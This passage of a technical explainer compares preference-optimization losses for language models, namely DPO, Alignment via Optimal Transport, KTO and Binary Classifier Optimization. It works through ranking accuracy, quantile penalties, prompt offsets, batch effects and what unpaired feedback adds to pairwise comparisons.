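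These results concern raw probabilities, whereas the DPO loss depends on implicit rewards, so they do not necessarily show that DPO fails at its own pairwise task. Raw probabilities and implicit rewards can order the same pair differently. In the record worked out earlier, the log-probability of the chosen response rose from −42 to −38. Suppose that the rejected response had gone from −22 to −26 instead of from −40 to −44. The loss would still be 0.37, and implicit reward would still order the pair correctly, but the policy would assign the rejected response about 160,000 times the probability of the chosen one.

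Chen and colleagues prove that the raw probabilities rank a pair correctly exactly when the loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc), where c is the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response minus that for the chosen one. Here c is 20 and β is 0.1, so the loss must be at most about 0.13. The implicit rewards rank the pair correctly at any loss below about 0.69.

They acknowledge the difference and consider raw probabilities more important in practice, since a deployed model samples from them. Even so, higher ranking accuracy did not always mean better outputs. Early in training, accuracy rose with the rate at which a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's own responses, but later the two moved in opposite directions. They also found that DPO rarely corrects a wrong ranking, which *FocalPO* (2025) cites as a reason to concentrate training on pairs the model already ranks correctly.

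Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the responses. On average, the models' implicit rewards ranked more than 99.3 percent of the training pairs correctly, with a loss below 0.04. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, accuracy was only 64.6 percent. Label disagreement or noise cannot explain the whole drop, because separate reward models built from the same language models and data reached 75.2 percent.

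Razin and colleagues attribute the difference to wording. DPO changes the probabilities of particular tokens, so raising the implicit reward of one answer can lower that of another answer with the same meaning but different words. When they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase the held-out responses, accuracy fell to 57.9 percent. In a simpler test, they trained models to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The models ranked all the original phrasings correctly but only about 2 percent of the paraphrased ones, which means they nearly always reversed the intended preference when the wording changed.

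Ranking accuracy does not always drop on held-out data. Models that Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics problems ranked 97.2 percent of held-out pairs correctly. But on *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, the implicit reward of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model trained with DPO ranked only 55.4 percent of pairs correctly. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a separate reward model of similar size, reached 70.0 percent.

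On training pairs, then, DPO can come close to the condition that guarantees dominance, but on new pairs it often does not. With an accuracy of 64.6 percent, the bound above guarantees only that the median chosen reward is at least as high as roughly the 15th percentile of the rejected rewards, and it does not constrain the lowest 35 percent of chosen rewards. The actual distributions may well be better ordered, since the bound covers the worst case. In the quantile plots that Melnyk and colleagues made from test pairs, the gap between chosen and rejected rewards was wider after AOT than after DPO. But even with a narrower gap, the chosen rewards dominate as long as they are higher at every quantile.

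The objection should therefore be stated more narrowly. If a model gets every comparison right, its two reward distributions are ordered on those pairs, but a low average loss or an accuracy above one half does not guarantee that ordering.

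## How does training on whole reward distributions work?

Alignment via Optimal Transport (AOT) needs one set of prompts with good responses and another set of prompts with bad responses. The two sets can contain entirely different prompts, because Melnyk and colleagues designed the main version for unpaired data. They train the policy so that its log ratios for the good responses have first-order stochastic dominance over its log ratios for the bad ones.

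Gradient descent cannot use a condition that is only true or false, so AOT replaces the dominance condition with a number that grows as the policy gets further from meeting it.

### Penalties on quantile gaps

The number is the average of a penalty h, applied to the gap between the two quantile functions at each share p. With n chosen and n rejected responses, this is an average over ranks:

(1/n) Σᵢ h(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎)

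Here u₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest chosen log ratio and v₍ᵢ₎ the i-th smallest rejected one. The table shows four penalties for datasets A and B from the previous section, with β = 1. Dataset A has chosen rewards 5, 1 and 3 and rejected rewards 0, 2 and 4. Dataset B has the same rejected rewards, but its chosen rewards are 1, 3 and −10. The "by prompt" columns pair each chosen response with the rejected response to the same prompt, as DPO does.

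| Penalty | h(t) | A, sorted | A, by prompt | B, sorted | B, by prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if t < 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Hinge | max(0, −t) | 0 | 0.67 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Squared hinge | max(0, −t)² | 0 | 0.67 | 34 | 65.3 |
| Logistic | log(1 + e^(−βt)) | 0.31 | 0.88 | 4.21 | 4.88 |

For dataset A, the sorted gaps are 1, 1 and 1, so the logistic loss is log(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.31. The gaps by prompt are 5, −1 and −1, so the DPO loss, which averages the logistic loss over the prompts, is 0.88.

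The 0-1 penalty measures the share of ranks at which dominance fails. A small change in a reward usually leaves the penalty unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. Melnyk and colleagues add that it could lead to risky policies when dominance cannot be achieved, because it penalizes a violation of 100 no more than a violation of 0.1.

The hinge penalty fixes this by growing with the size of the violation. It equals the average distance the chosen rewards would have to move to reach the nearest distribution that dominates. Its gradient is as strong for small violations as for large ones, which tends to concentrate the remaining violations in a few ranks. The squared hinge tends to spread them across more ranks, because its gradient fades as a violation shrinks and many small violations can persist for a long time.

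Worse, the model learns nothing if the squared hinge has no margin. At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every log ratio is 0 and the two distributions are equal. Equal distributions satisfy the definition of dominance, so the loss and its gradient are both zero. Melnyk and colleagues therefore use max(0, m − t)², which stays positive until the gap reaches a margin m. They also tried least squares, (m − t)², which also penalizes gaps larger than m. The logistic penalty needs no margin, because its gradient is nonzero even when the gap is zero or positive, and it worked best in their tests.

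AOT's loss only penalizes violations of dominance, so a trained policy may still have some. A few later papers, such as *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025), nevertheless describe AOT as enforcing dominance.

### Why sorting gives the cheapest pairing

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Here, matching a chosen reward u with a rejected reward v costs h(u − v). Solving such problems exactly is usually expensive, and *PLOT* (2026) gives the typical cost as n³ log n operations. Rewards are single numbers, however, and for single numbers and a convex penalty there is a shortcut. Melnyk and colleagues take it from a textbook by Filippo Santambrogio:

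∫₀¹ h(Q_chosen(p) − Q_rejected(p)) dp = the lowest average of h(u − v) over all ways of pairing the two distributions

For two lists of the same length, the cheapest pairing is the rank-by-rank matching from the previous section.

Sorting the chosen and rejected rewards before pairing them minimizes the total of a convex penalty on their gaps. In dataset A, the first two prompts give the pairs (5, 0) and (1, 2), with gaps of 5 and −1. If we swap the rejected rewards, the pairs become (5, 2) and (1, 0), with gaps of 3 and 1. The gaps still add up to 4 but are closer together, so the total of a convex penalty cannot rise. The logistic total for these two pairs falls from 1.32 to 0.36. Any pairing that is out of order contains two pairs that we can swap in this way, so we can continue until both lists are sorted. In dataset A, the first swap lowers the average loss from 0.88 to 0.56, and a second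 swap completes the sort and lowers it to 0.31.

This minimum is taken over a set of pairings that includes the pairing by prompt, so for the same data and convex penalty, the unpaired AOT loss never exceeds the pairwise loss. With the logistic penalty, the pairwise loss is the DPO loss. A low AOT loss does not guarantee a low DPO loss, however. In the earlier example with 1,000 prompts and 999 misordered pairs, the AOT loss is 0.31 and the DPO loss is 1.31 when neighbouring rewards are 1 apart.

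AOT thus imposes a weaker requirement than pairwise training, which is easy to miss when it is presented as a remedy for what pairwise training leaves out. Its clearest advantage is that it can use data with only one response per prompt.

The convexity condition is necessary. Under the 0-1 penalty, which is not convex, pairing by sorting on dataset B gives a penalty of 1, higher than the 0.33 from pairing by prompt.

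### One training step

The unpaired algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Draw b chosen and b rejected responses, each with its prompt.
2. Compute every response's log ratio under the current policy and the reference model.
3. Sort the chosen and rejected log ratios separately and match them by rank.
4. Average −log σ(β(u₍ᵢ₎ − v₍ᵢ₎)) over the ranks, and update the policy with the matching held fixed.

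Without the sorting, this would be DPO on paired data. TRL, Hugging Face's fine-tuning library, offers AOT as a loss option in its DPO trainer, and the *TRL documentation* lists the β of 0.01 from the original experiments.

Sorting changes only how strongly each response influences the update. DPO and AOT both raise the probabilities of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones. DPO gives a chosen response a weight of σ(−β × gap), where the gap is between its reward and that of the rejected response to the same prompt. AOT uses the same formula but measures the gap against the rejected response of the same rank. On dataset A with β = 1, DPO gives the correctly ordered pair a weight of 0.007 and each misordered pair 0.73, so its update comes almost entirely from the misordered pairs. AOT gives all three pairs a weight of 0.27 because it doesn't take into account which ones are misordered.

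The first update is identical under DPO and AOT if both use the same batch, because every gap is zero and every weight is one half. With β = 0.01, the methods also stay close for a while, since even a gap of 20 in log ratio gives a weight of 0.45. The methods differ substantially only when gaps reach the hundreds.

DPO and AOT also differ when raters disagree. Suppose that on many prompts the better response has an implicit reward of g and the other has 0, that 73 percent of raters choose the better one, and that β is 1. The DPO loss is lowest when g is about 1, where the Bradley-Terry probability matches the raters. AOT sorts the chosen and rejected rewards separately and compares them rank by rank. The lowest 27 percent of both lists are zeros and the highest 27 percent of both are g, so these ranks contribute the same loss whatever g is. The middle 46 percent compare g with 0, and their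 loss keeps falling as g grows. The AOT loss therefore has no minimum. Training on it favors an ever larger gap as long as a majority prefers the response, so the size of an implicit reward gap no longer estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another.

The sorted loss also has a weaker link to the KL penalty. In DPO, β is the penalty's strength because the fitted preference probabilities correspond to an optimal policy. The sorted loss does not fit preference probabilities, so its β sets the scale of the penalty without that guarantee. In practice, the learning rate and the number of updates have to limit how far the policy moves.

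### Small batches

Dominance is defined over whole distributions, but a GPU can hold only a few responses at once, so the algorithm sorts only the responses in each batch. In the experiments by Melnyk and colleagues, memory limited each GPU to 35 samples, while the main dataset had more than 60,000 pairs.

With paired data and a batch size of one, unpaired AOT has nothing to sort, so it is exactly DPO. If we draw whole pairs from dataset A, the average AOT loss is 0.88 with batches of one pair, 0.56 with two and 0.31 with three. The average can only fall or stay the same as the batch grows, because a larger batch allows every matching that a smaller one does and some others. In practice, AOT therefore falls between DPO and sorting the full dataset, and the batch size determines how close it is to each.

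Small batches are least informative about the tails. In a batch of 35 chosen responses, the lowest rank represents roughly the worst 3 percent of the distribution, and about 70 percent of such batches contain no response from the worst 1 percent. When one appears, the algorithm compares its reward with the lowest rejected reward in that batch, which is probably not from the bottom 1 percent of the rejected distribution.

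With a finite batch, the gradient of the sorted loss can have a related bias, meaning that its average differs from the gradient of the full objective. Melnyk and colleagues prove that this bias vanishes as the number of samples goes to infinity, provided that rewards and gradients are bounded, the rewards have a continuous distribution and the penalty is smooth. They found that their benchmark score rose with batch size, and Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* page also recommends larger batches per GPU.

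Holding the matching fixed during an update is another approximation, because changing the policy can change the ranks. A smoothed version of sorting lets the gradient account for this, but it performed about as well as ordinary sorting, so the approximation seems to matter little.

### Ranking responses to different prompts

A more serious difficulty is that unpaired AOT sorts implicit rewards across different prompts. Even for the optimal policy, these rewards differ from the true rewards by β log Z(x). This term cancels in DPO because both responses answer the same prompt, but unpaired AOT compares responses to different prompts, whose values of Z(x) generally differ. Melnyk and colleagues include the term when they derive DPO, but define unpaired dominance using only the log ratio.

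The omission can make the best policy look bad. Let β be 1, and consider two prompts:

- An easy question, for which the reference model writes a good answer with reward 5 in 90 percent of cases and a useless one with reward 0 otherwise.
- A hard question, for which it writes a passable answer with reward 1 in 10 percent of cases and a useless one with reward 0 otherwise.

A rater who sees one response at a time labels the good answer as chosen and the passable answer as rejected. This matches the order of their true rewards, 5 and 1. However, the optimal policy raises the probability of the good answer from 90 to 99.9 percent and that of the passable answer from 10 to 23 percent. The chosen response therefore has a lower log ratio (0.10) than the rejected response (0.84), so the optimal policy violates the dominance constraint.

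No policy can fix this by answering the easy question better, since a probability of 90 percent can grow by a factor of at most 1.11. To satisfy the constraint, the policy must give the passable answer to the hard question at most 11.1 percent of the time, so it gives useless answers at least 89 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent under the optimal policy. Real responses have such small probabilities that the limit on growth rarely matters, but training still pushes down the probability of the rejected response in the same way.

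Prompt offsets do less damage when every prompt has both a chosen and a rejected response. An optimal policy that ranks each pair correctly still satisfies dominance, by the proof in the previous section. But the offsets affect which responses the sort matches with each other, and therefore how much weight each response receives.

The offsets are hard to correct because Z(x) is hard to estimate. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) point out that Z(x) is the average of exp(r / β) over the reference model's responses, so a few rare responses with high rewards can dominate it. If the rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β is 0.1, they calculate that a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

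In the normal case, the offset β log Z(x) equals the average reward plus the variance divided by 2β, so it depends on how much the reference model's rewards vary as well as on their average. Two prompts with the same average reward but standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 would have offsets 2.2 apart at β = 0.1. Real rewards are unlikely to be normal that far into the tail, so these figures are only a rough guide.

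Other methods that compare responses across prompts have the same problem. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) contrasts chosen and rejected responses to different prompts, and acknowledges that the difference between their Z(x) terms reflects how well the reference model handles each prompt. To handle this, it assumes that similar prompts have similar values of Z(x) and weights the contrasts by similarity. The loss, as written in *Diffusion-RPO* (2024), averages over every combination of a chosen and a rejected response in the batch. AOT uses only the combinations that the sort selects, regardless of whether their prompts are similar.

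Some training methods for models that process images compare the same text given two different images. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that cancelling Z in this comparison is unjustified and shows that doing so changes the weights in the gradient. Training on single responses involves no subtraction that could cancel Z, and *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) concludes that a method must then learn Z explicitly.

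Matrenok and colleagues avoid the estimate by changing the reward. For each prompt, they generate responses from the reference model and score them with a reward model. The new reward of a response is the share of these reference responses that score no higher than it does. If the original scores are continuous, the new rewards of reference responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Z(x) is then β(e^(1/β) − 1) for every prompt, and the offset at β = 0.1 is 0.77.

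With such rewards, ranking log ratios across prompts would be valid. But the ranking would instead measure how much better each response is than what the reference model usually writes for that prompt, so the passable answer to the hard question would rank near the top. The method also needs a reward model and extra generated responses, whereas AOT needs only labels.

### The paired version

Melnyk and colleagues also propose a version for data with two responses per prompt, which avoids the offset problem. DPO's condition for a single record can be rearranged as

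log(π(chosen | x) / π(rejected | x)) ≥ log(π_ref(chosen | x) / π_ref(rejected | x))

Paired AOT compares the policy's margins with the reference model's. A margin is the log-probability a model gives the chosen response minus the log-probability it gives the rejected one. In the record worked out at the beginning, the reference model's log-probabilities were −42 and −40, a margin of −2, and the policy's were −38 and −44, a margin of 6. Paired AOT requires the distribution of the policy's margins to dominate that of the reference model's. The program sorts both sets of margins and applies the same penalty to the gaps. Because each margin involves only one prompt, Z(x) cancels before the sort.

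The DPO loss depends on the policy's margin minus the reference model's margin on the same record. By the same exchange argument, the paired AOT loss is therefore never higher than the DPO loss, and it too can be low even when the policy does worse on individual records. Suppose the reference model has margins of 4 and 0 on two records, and the policy has margins of 1 and 5. On the first record, the policy favours the chosen response less than the reference model does. Once sorted, though, the policy's margins of 1 and 5 dominate the reference margins of 0 and 4. With β = 1, the paired AOT loss is 0.31 and the DPO loss is 1.53.

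How often this happens depends on the spread of the reference margins. A long response has a much lower probability than a short one, so margins can differ by hundreds just because the responses differ in length. If training changes each margin by much less than the distance to its neighbours in the batch, the order stays the same and paired AOT makes exactly the same update as DPO.

### What the sample-complexity theorem guarantees

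A policy trained on n samples might satisfy dominance on those samples and fail on new ones. Let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise the sorted loss on n chosen and n rejected samples, and θ* those that minimise it on the full distributions from which the samples came. Melnyk and colleagues prove that

average violation of θ̂ on the full distributions ≤ violation of θ* + C / √n

The excess halves when the amount of data quadruples. The constant C depends on several assumptions:

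- The penalty is convex and bounded, and changes at a limited rate.
- The implicit rewards lie between −M and M, which a developer can ensure by clamping them.
- The policy class is smooth, so the log ratio of any response changes at a limited rate as the parameters change, and the parameters lie in a bounded region.

If we also assume that some policy in the class achieves dominance, and we use the squared hinge penalty, the violation itself shrinks to zero at the same rate.

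That last result is weaker than it sounds. The additional assumption always holds because the policy class includes the reference model, which achieves dominance because all its log ratios are 0. But this means the reference model also has zero violation for any n, without any fine-tuning. Melnyk and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a policy has only a small violation yet no quantile improves. The general inequality is more informative for the logistic penalty, which they used in practice, because that penalty still distinguishes a large gap from no gap.

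The rate of 1/√n is possible partly because the rewards are single numbers. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) lists fast estimation among the advantages of one-dimensional transport. The search over policies is harder, and in the proof it contributes a term that grows with √(d / n), where d is the number of parameters, though the final statement absorbs d into the constant. For 7 billion parameters and 60,000 samples, √(d / n) is about 340. Melnyk and colleagues trained a much smaller set of added parameters, but even with 10 million it would be about 13. Unless the other constants are tiny, a bound that large gives no useful guarantee for a logistic loss that starts at 0.69. Such bounds are often far too pessimistic for neural networks, so the calculation leaves open whether AOT generalizes well at this scale.

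The theorem also assumes that training finds the exact minimum of an objective computed by sorting all n samples, whereas real training takes gradient steps on small batches. It further assumes that new samples come from the same sources as the old ones. If other models wrote the responses in the dataset, the theorem applies to the implicit rewards of further responses by those models, not to those of the trained policy's own outputs.

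Even perfect dominance on logged responses does not determine how probable the policy makes them. If the log ratios of all chosen and rejected responses fall by 100, the quantile gaps and the AOT loss stay the same. The vertical axis of the published quantile plots runs from −1000 to 0, which suggests that training made most of the logged responses less likely, including many chosen ones. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) illustrates the danger for DPO with three possible responses, A, B and C, of which only A and B appear in the data. Training may move probability from both A and B to C, which nobody has judged. The paper proposes encouraging the model to preserve the total probability of A and B while it learns which is better. Neither version of AOT includes a term that does this.

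Two later papers use optimal transport without ordering the rewards of whole responses. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2025) use it within DPO to give more weight to the meaningful tokens in a response, and *PLOT* applies it to the model's output distribution over text. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) is closer to AOT but applies dominance to the costs of responses that the policy generates, so its constraint applies to the outputs users would see.

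## What does unpaired feedback tell a model that comparisons do not?

A person who labels a single response good or bad has to hold it against some standard. The simplest model of this judgment gives the rater a threshold τ and assumes that

P(good | x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − τ)

Unpaired feedback can be modeled with the Bradley-Terry formula by replacing the second response's reward with a fixed threshold τ. A response whose reward r(x, y) equals τ gets a good label half the time. With enough labels, a developer can estimate r(x, y) − τ from the log-odds of a good label.

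In the earlier example of two prompts, rewards of 1 and 0 on the second prompt led to the same comparisons as rewards of −2 and −3. With τ = 0, raters would label the two responses good 73 and 50 percent of the time in the first case, but 12 and 5 percent of the time in the second. A few dozen labels would usually be enough to tell which case is true, which no number of comparisons could do. Labels therefore put responses to different prompts on one scale, with τ as its zero point, and this makes it possible to estimate what share of responses falls below a fixed standard. As with comparisons, the unit of reward still comes from an assumption about how noisy raters are.

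### Thresholds that vary

All of this requires the same τ for every prompt. If each prompt has its own threshold τ(x), we can add any h(x) to both the rewards and the threshold of a prompt without changing a single label probability. The labels then determine only differences within a prompt, which comparisons determine too. A rater who calls an answer "good, for such a hard question" is using a threshold of this kind. (The theorem that comparisons don't determine human value needed the same assumption of a fixed reference point.)

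Thresholds that differ between raters do less harm if every rater sees a random mix of prompts, because better responses still get more good labels overall. But suppose lenient raters with τ = 0 label all the essays and strict raters with τ = 2 label all the code. An essay with reward 1 then gets a good label 73 percent of the time and a program with reward 2 only 50 percent of the time, even though the program is the better response. A developer who knows who gave each label can correct for this if some raters worked on both kinds of prompt.

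Ratings can bring scores derived from comparisons into closer agreement, but using them to compare scores across categories assumes that different raters use the scale in the same way. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had experts rate 150 Chinese paintings in three categories from 1 to 5. The experts also compared pairs of paintings within each category, just as language model raters compare responses within one prompt. Two statistical methods for turning the comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points. When the researchers tied both methods to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the difference fell to 0.16. However, a different group of five experts judged each category, and the study did not check whether a 4 from the landscape experts meant the same as a 4 from the figure-painting experts.

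### Good labels from easy prompts

Even with one shared threshold, labels can mislead a training method. Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe a deployed model that writes well but codes badly, so that writing prompts dominate its good labels and coding prompts its bad ones. Suppose that each type of prompt has a careful and a careless response, that the careful one is always better by 1, and that raters with τ = 0 label each response 100 times:

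| Prompt | Response | Reward | Good labels | Bad labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Careful | 3 | 95 | 5 |
| Writing | Careless | 2 | 88 | 12 |
| Coding | Careful | −2 | 12 | 88 |
| Coding | Careless | −3 | 5 | 95 |

A classifier that uses only the prompt predicts 91.5 percent of these labels correctly, while one that uses only whether the response is careful predicts 53.5 percent. The labels therefore depend more on the prompt than on carefulness, which is what the developer wants the model to learn. In a direct comparison, raters would prefer the careful response 73 percent of the time on both prompts, and the difficulty of the prompt would not affect the result. Separating the effects of prompt and response is harder when each prompt appears only once, with one response, as is common in unpaired data. A good response then cannot be distinguished from an easy prompt without assumptions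 about how prompts resemble each other.

The labels are correct here, since the writing answers are better, but a policy cannot represent that fact. A label gives information about r(x, y) − τ, while the implicit reward of the best policy is r(x, y) − β log Z(x), and the difference between the two depends on the prompt. No policy can make every response to a writing prompt more likely, because the probabilities must add up to one.

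The level of a reward still matters for training in one respect, because it shows how a logged response compares with what the model would otherwise write. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset whose chosen responses tend to score 8 out of 10 and whose rejected ones tend to score 6. A model that already scores 9 may get worse if training makes the chosen responses more likely. In the formula, β log Z(x) is at least the reference model's average reward, so if that average is 9, the best policy lowers the probability of both responses. The comparison is the same whether the model averages 9 or 5, so DPO cannot distinguish the two cases. This was a practical concern at the time, since about 80 percent of the chosen responses in UltraFeedback came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model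 being trained in the paper.

One approach uses two losses that specify whether the probability of each response should rise or fall. The first raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The second lowers both probabilities while widening the gap between them. To choose between the losses, the developer needs some absolute measure of quality for both the data and the model.

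### The KTO loss, term by term

For each labelled response, KTO compares the log ratio with a reference point z₀ and charges a loss of

- λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (log ratio − z₀))) if the label is good
- λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − log ratio))) if the label is bad

The loss on a good response falls as its log ratio rises above z₀, and the loss on a bad response falls as its log ratio drops below z₀. In the earlier record, the good response has a log ratio of +4 and the bad one has −4. With β = 0.1, z₀ = 2 and both weights λ equal to 1, the loss is 0.45 on the good response and 0.35 on the bad one.

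β determines how quickly the loss levels off. The weights λ_D and λ_U set the relative importance of good and bad examples, and they also correct for unequal numbers. Ethayarajh and colleagues advise that the total weight of the good examples be 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones, so with one good label for every ten bad ones, λ_D should be 10 to 15 times λ_U. For tasks where avoiding harm matters most, such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the bad examples more total weight.

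The reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model. The reasoning is that if a policy raises the log ratio of a good response just by drifting from the reference model in general, z₀ rises too and the loss does not improve. Gradients do not pass through z₀, so it affects only each example's weight.

With the exact divergence for each prompt, z₀ would also remove the prompt offset. For the best policy, β times the log ratio is r(x, y) − β log Z(x), and β · z₀ is the average reward of the policy's own responses minus the same β log Z(x). When we subtract, β log Z(x) cancels and leaves

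β · (log ratio − z₀) = r(x, y) − average reward of the policy's responses to x

This is the threshold model with a separate threshold for each prompt, set at the policy's average. In its ideal form, KTO therefore assumes that raters judge a response against what the model usually writes for that prompt, and it does not use a scale shared across prompts.

In practice, the program estimates the divergence, because computing it exactly would require sampling from the policy, which is slow. It pairs each prompt in a small batch with the response to the next prompt, so a tax question might be paired with a poem. It then averages the log ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate is biased. It can be too low because a policy may learn to avoid a bad text whatever the prompt, while replacing negative averages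 with zero raises it. They use mismatched pairs because the matched responses were often picked for being unusually good or bad. They also argue that people, too, judge an output partly against what they have seen recently.

The program also uses the same estimate for every prompt in the batch, so β log Z(x) no longer cancels. Easy and hard prompts therefore share a reference point that doesn't suit either.

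The estimate does seem to help. When Ethayarajh and colleagues set z₀ to zero, accuracy fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and by 3.6 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in parallel, and their exact probabilities take too much computation to calculate. For these models, Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization*, replaced the estimate with a simpler reference point, the average estimated log ratio of the batch's own responses. They prove that no other baseline shared by the whole batch gives less noisy centred values. But this average is also a single number for all prompts, and it changes with the share of good labels in the batch.

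### Extreme examples and noisy labels

The KTO gradient for an example is proportional to s(1 − s), where s = σ(β · (log ratio − z₀)). This weight peaks at 0.25 when the log ratio equals z₀ and shrinks towards zero on both sides. With β = 0.1, a good response whose log ratio is 50 below z₀ has a weight of 0.0066, less than 3 percent of the maximum. In DPO, a pair whose chosen response has a log ratio 50 below the rejected one's instead has a weight of 0.993, close to its maximum of 1.

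KTO gives almost no weight to a response labelled good when that label conflicts sharply with the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues see both a benefit and a drawback in this. If the label is a mistake, KTO avoids fitting it, but if the label is right, KTO ignores an example that is important for correcting the policy. They suggest a lower β and more passes through the data to reduce this underfitting. The drawback is the greater concern for tail risk, because KTO also gives almost no weight to a bad response that the policy has made far more likely than the reference model did.

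KTO's implicit rewards do not estimate how far a response lies above the threshold, even if the labels contain that information. Suppose that 73 percent of raters call a response good and the λ weights are equal. The average loss is 0.73(1 − s) + 0.27s = 0.73 − 0.46s, which keeps falling until s reaches 1. KTO therefore keeps pushing towards the majority label instead of settling at the log-odds of 1 that the threshold model implies.

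### When raters contradict each other

Ethayarajh and colleagues present this behaviour as an advantage in their Theorem 4.3. Let a prompt have only two responses, A and B. Of the raters, 60 percent prefer A, the reference model gives B twice A's probability, and β is 1. DPO's loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap matches the raters' log-odds, which means

π(A) / π(B) = (0.6 / 0.4) × (1/3) / (2/3) = 0.75

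The trained policy writes A about 43 percent of the time and B 57 percent, so the response that most raters rejected is still more likely. If we split the same comparisons into labels, 60 percent of A's labels are good, compared with 40 percent of B's. By the theorem, each KTO update with equal λ weights then raises A's probability relative to B's. Nothing in the loss stops this, so with enough updates the policy would write A almost every time.

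There is a good defence of DPO here. It moves the model in the right direction, raising A's probability from 33 to 43 percent. A KL penalty is meant to retain some of the reference model's leaning, and DPO retains exactly the amount that maximises the penalised objective. By this objective, always following the majority is worse than not training at all. A 60 percent preference corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. With B's reward set to zero, the 43 percent policy scores 0.15, the untrained reference model scores 0.14, and a policy that always writes A scores −0.69.

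A developer who wants the majority's choice to win can lower β. Below about 0.58, DPO also favours A, and at the common setting of 0.1 it produces A 97 percent of the time. To reverse the result at that setting, the reference model would have to give B more than 58 times A's probability. Such a ratio is not unusual for two specific texts, because it is a difference of only about 4 in log-probability. Even so, the theorem reflects a disagreement about how much the reference model should count, more than a defect in DPO. KTO sides with the majority, which Ethayarajh and colleagues warn conflicts with many theories of fairness.

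The theorem also isn't about unpaired feedback itself, because its labels come from comparisons. A "good" label means only that the response was better than the other one in its pair, so the labels add no information about how good a response is in absolute terms. The same is true of any experiment that trains KTO on split pairs, so if KTO beats DPO there, the reason is the loss rather than the kind of feedback.

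### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung and colleagues' method is closer to the threshold model. It treats the policy as a classifier that predicts good and bad labels, where the log-odds of a good label is the implicit reward, β times the log ratio. If u is the implicit reward of a chosen response and v is that of a rejected one, the standard cross-entropy loss for this classifier is −log σ(u) − log σ(−v), while the DPO loss is −log σ(u − v).

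The cross-entropy loss is always larger. To prove this, note that −log σ(t) = log(1 + e^(−t)). The cross-entropy loss is then the logarithm of

(1 + e^(−u))(1 + e^v) = 1 + e^(−(u − v)) + e^(−u) + e^v

The DPO loss is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right. The other two terms are positive, so the cross-entropy loss exceeds the DPO loss on every pair, and therefore on average. If training makes the cross-entropy loss small, the DPO loss is small too, even though the classifier is trained on each response separately.

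For the record with implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.4, the cross-entropy loss is 1.03 and the DPO loss is 0.37. To narrow this gap, Jung and colleagues subtract a constant δ from every implicit reward. This leaves u − v unchanged, so the bound still holds. The best δ for a pair is the midpoint of its two rewards. Unpaired data has no such midpoint, so they use the one between the average rewards of the good and bad responses.

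The two losses can fit different reward gaps even though one is an upper bound on the other. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73 percent of the time, and we label the preferred response in each comparison good and the other bad. DPO fits a reward gap of 1. A is labeled good 73 percent of the time and B 27 percent, so a classifier that can set both rewards freely fits 1 for A and −1 for B, a gap of 2.

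The bound also assumes that good and bad responses come from the same prompts. When they do not, Jung and colleagues correct for the difference by multiplying the loss on each bad example by p₊(x) / p₋(x), the prompt's frequency among the good labels divided by its frequency among the bad ones. They estimate this ratio by training a small classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether its label is good.

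In the writing and coding example, the ratio is about 11 for writing prompts and 0.09 for coding prompts. After weighting, the bad labels count as 183 for writing and 17 for coding, the same as the good labels, and the prompt no longer predicts the label. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the careful response if the reference model gives it half the time, β is 1 and δ is 0:

| | Writing | Coding |
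|---|---|---|
| Optimum of the KL-penalised objective | 73% | 73% |
| Cross-entropy loss, unweighted | 53% | 96% |
| Cross-entropy loss, weighted by prompt | 69% | 73% |

Without the weights, the policy learns almost nothing about care on writing prompts and changes too much on coding prompts, because training fits it to reward levels that it cannot represent. With the weights, it comes close to the optimum on both. The weights work by removing the difference in reward level between the prompts, which is the information that labels add to comparisons.

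This correction also makes the 183 bad labels on coding count only as much as 17, so the model trains least on the prompts where it does worst. Jung and colleagues tried reweighting the good examples instead. Of the variants they compared, reweighting the good examples worked best on responses from one source model, but it did worse than no correction on responses from another.

Their experiments support the concern about mismatched prompts. The good responses came mainly from one group of tasks and the bad ones mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO and the unweighted classifier both fell below the starting model on the tasks that had supplied the bad responses, while the weighted classifier stayed above it. A separate test used a small model, with 1.6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 as the judge. The differences there were small: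 the win rate against GPT-3.5 Turbo was 12.2 percent with the plain classifier loss, 13.8 with the shift, 14.8 with the weights and 16.2 with both.

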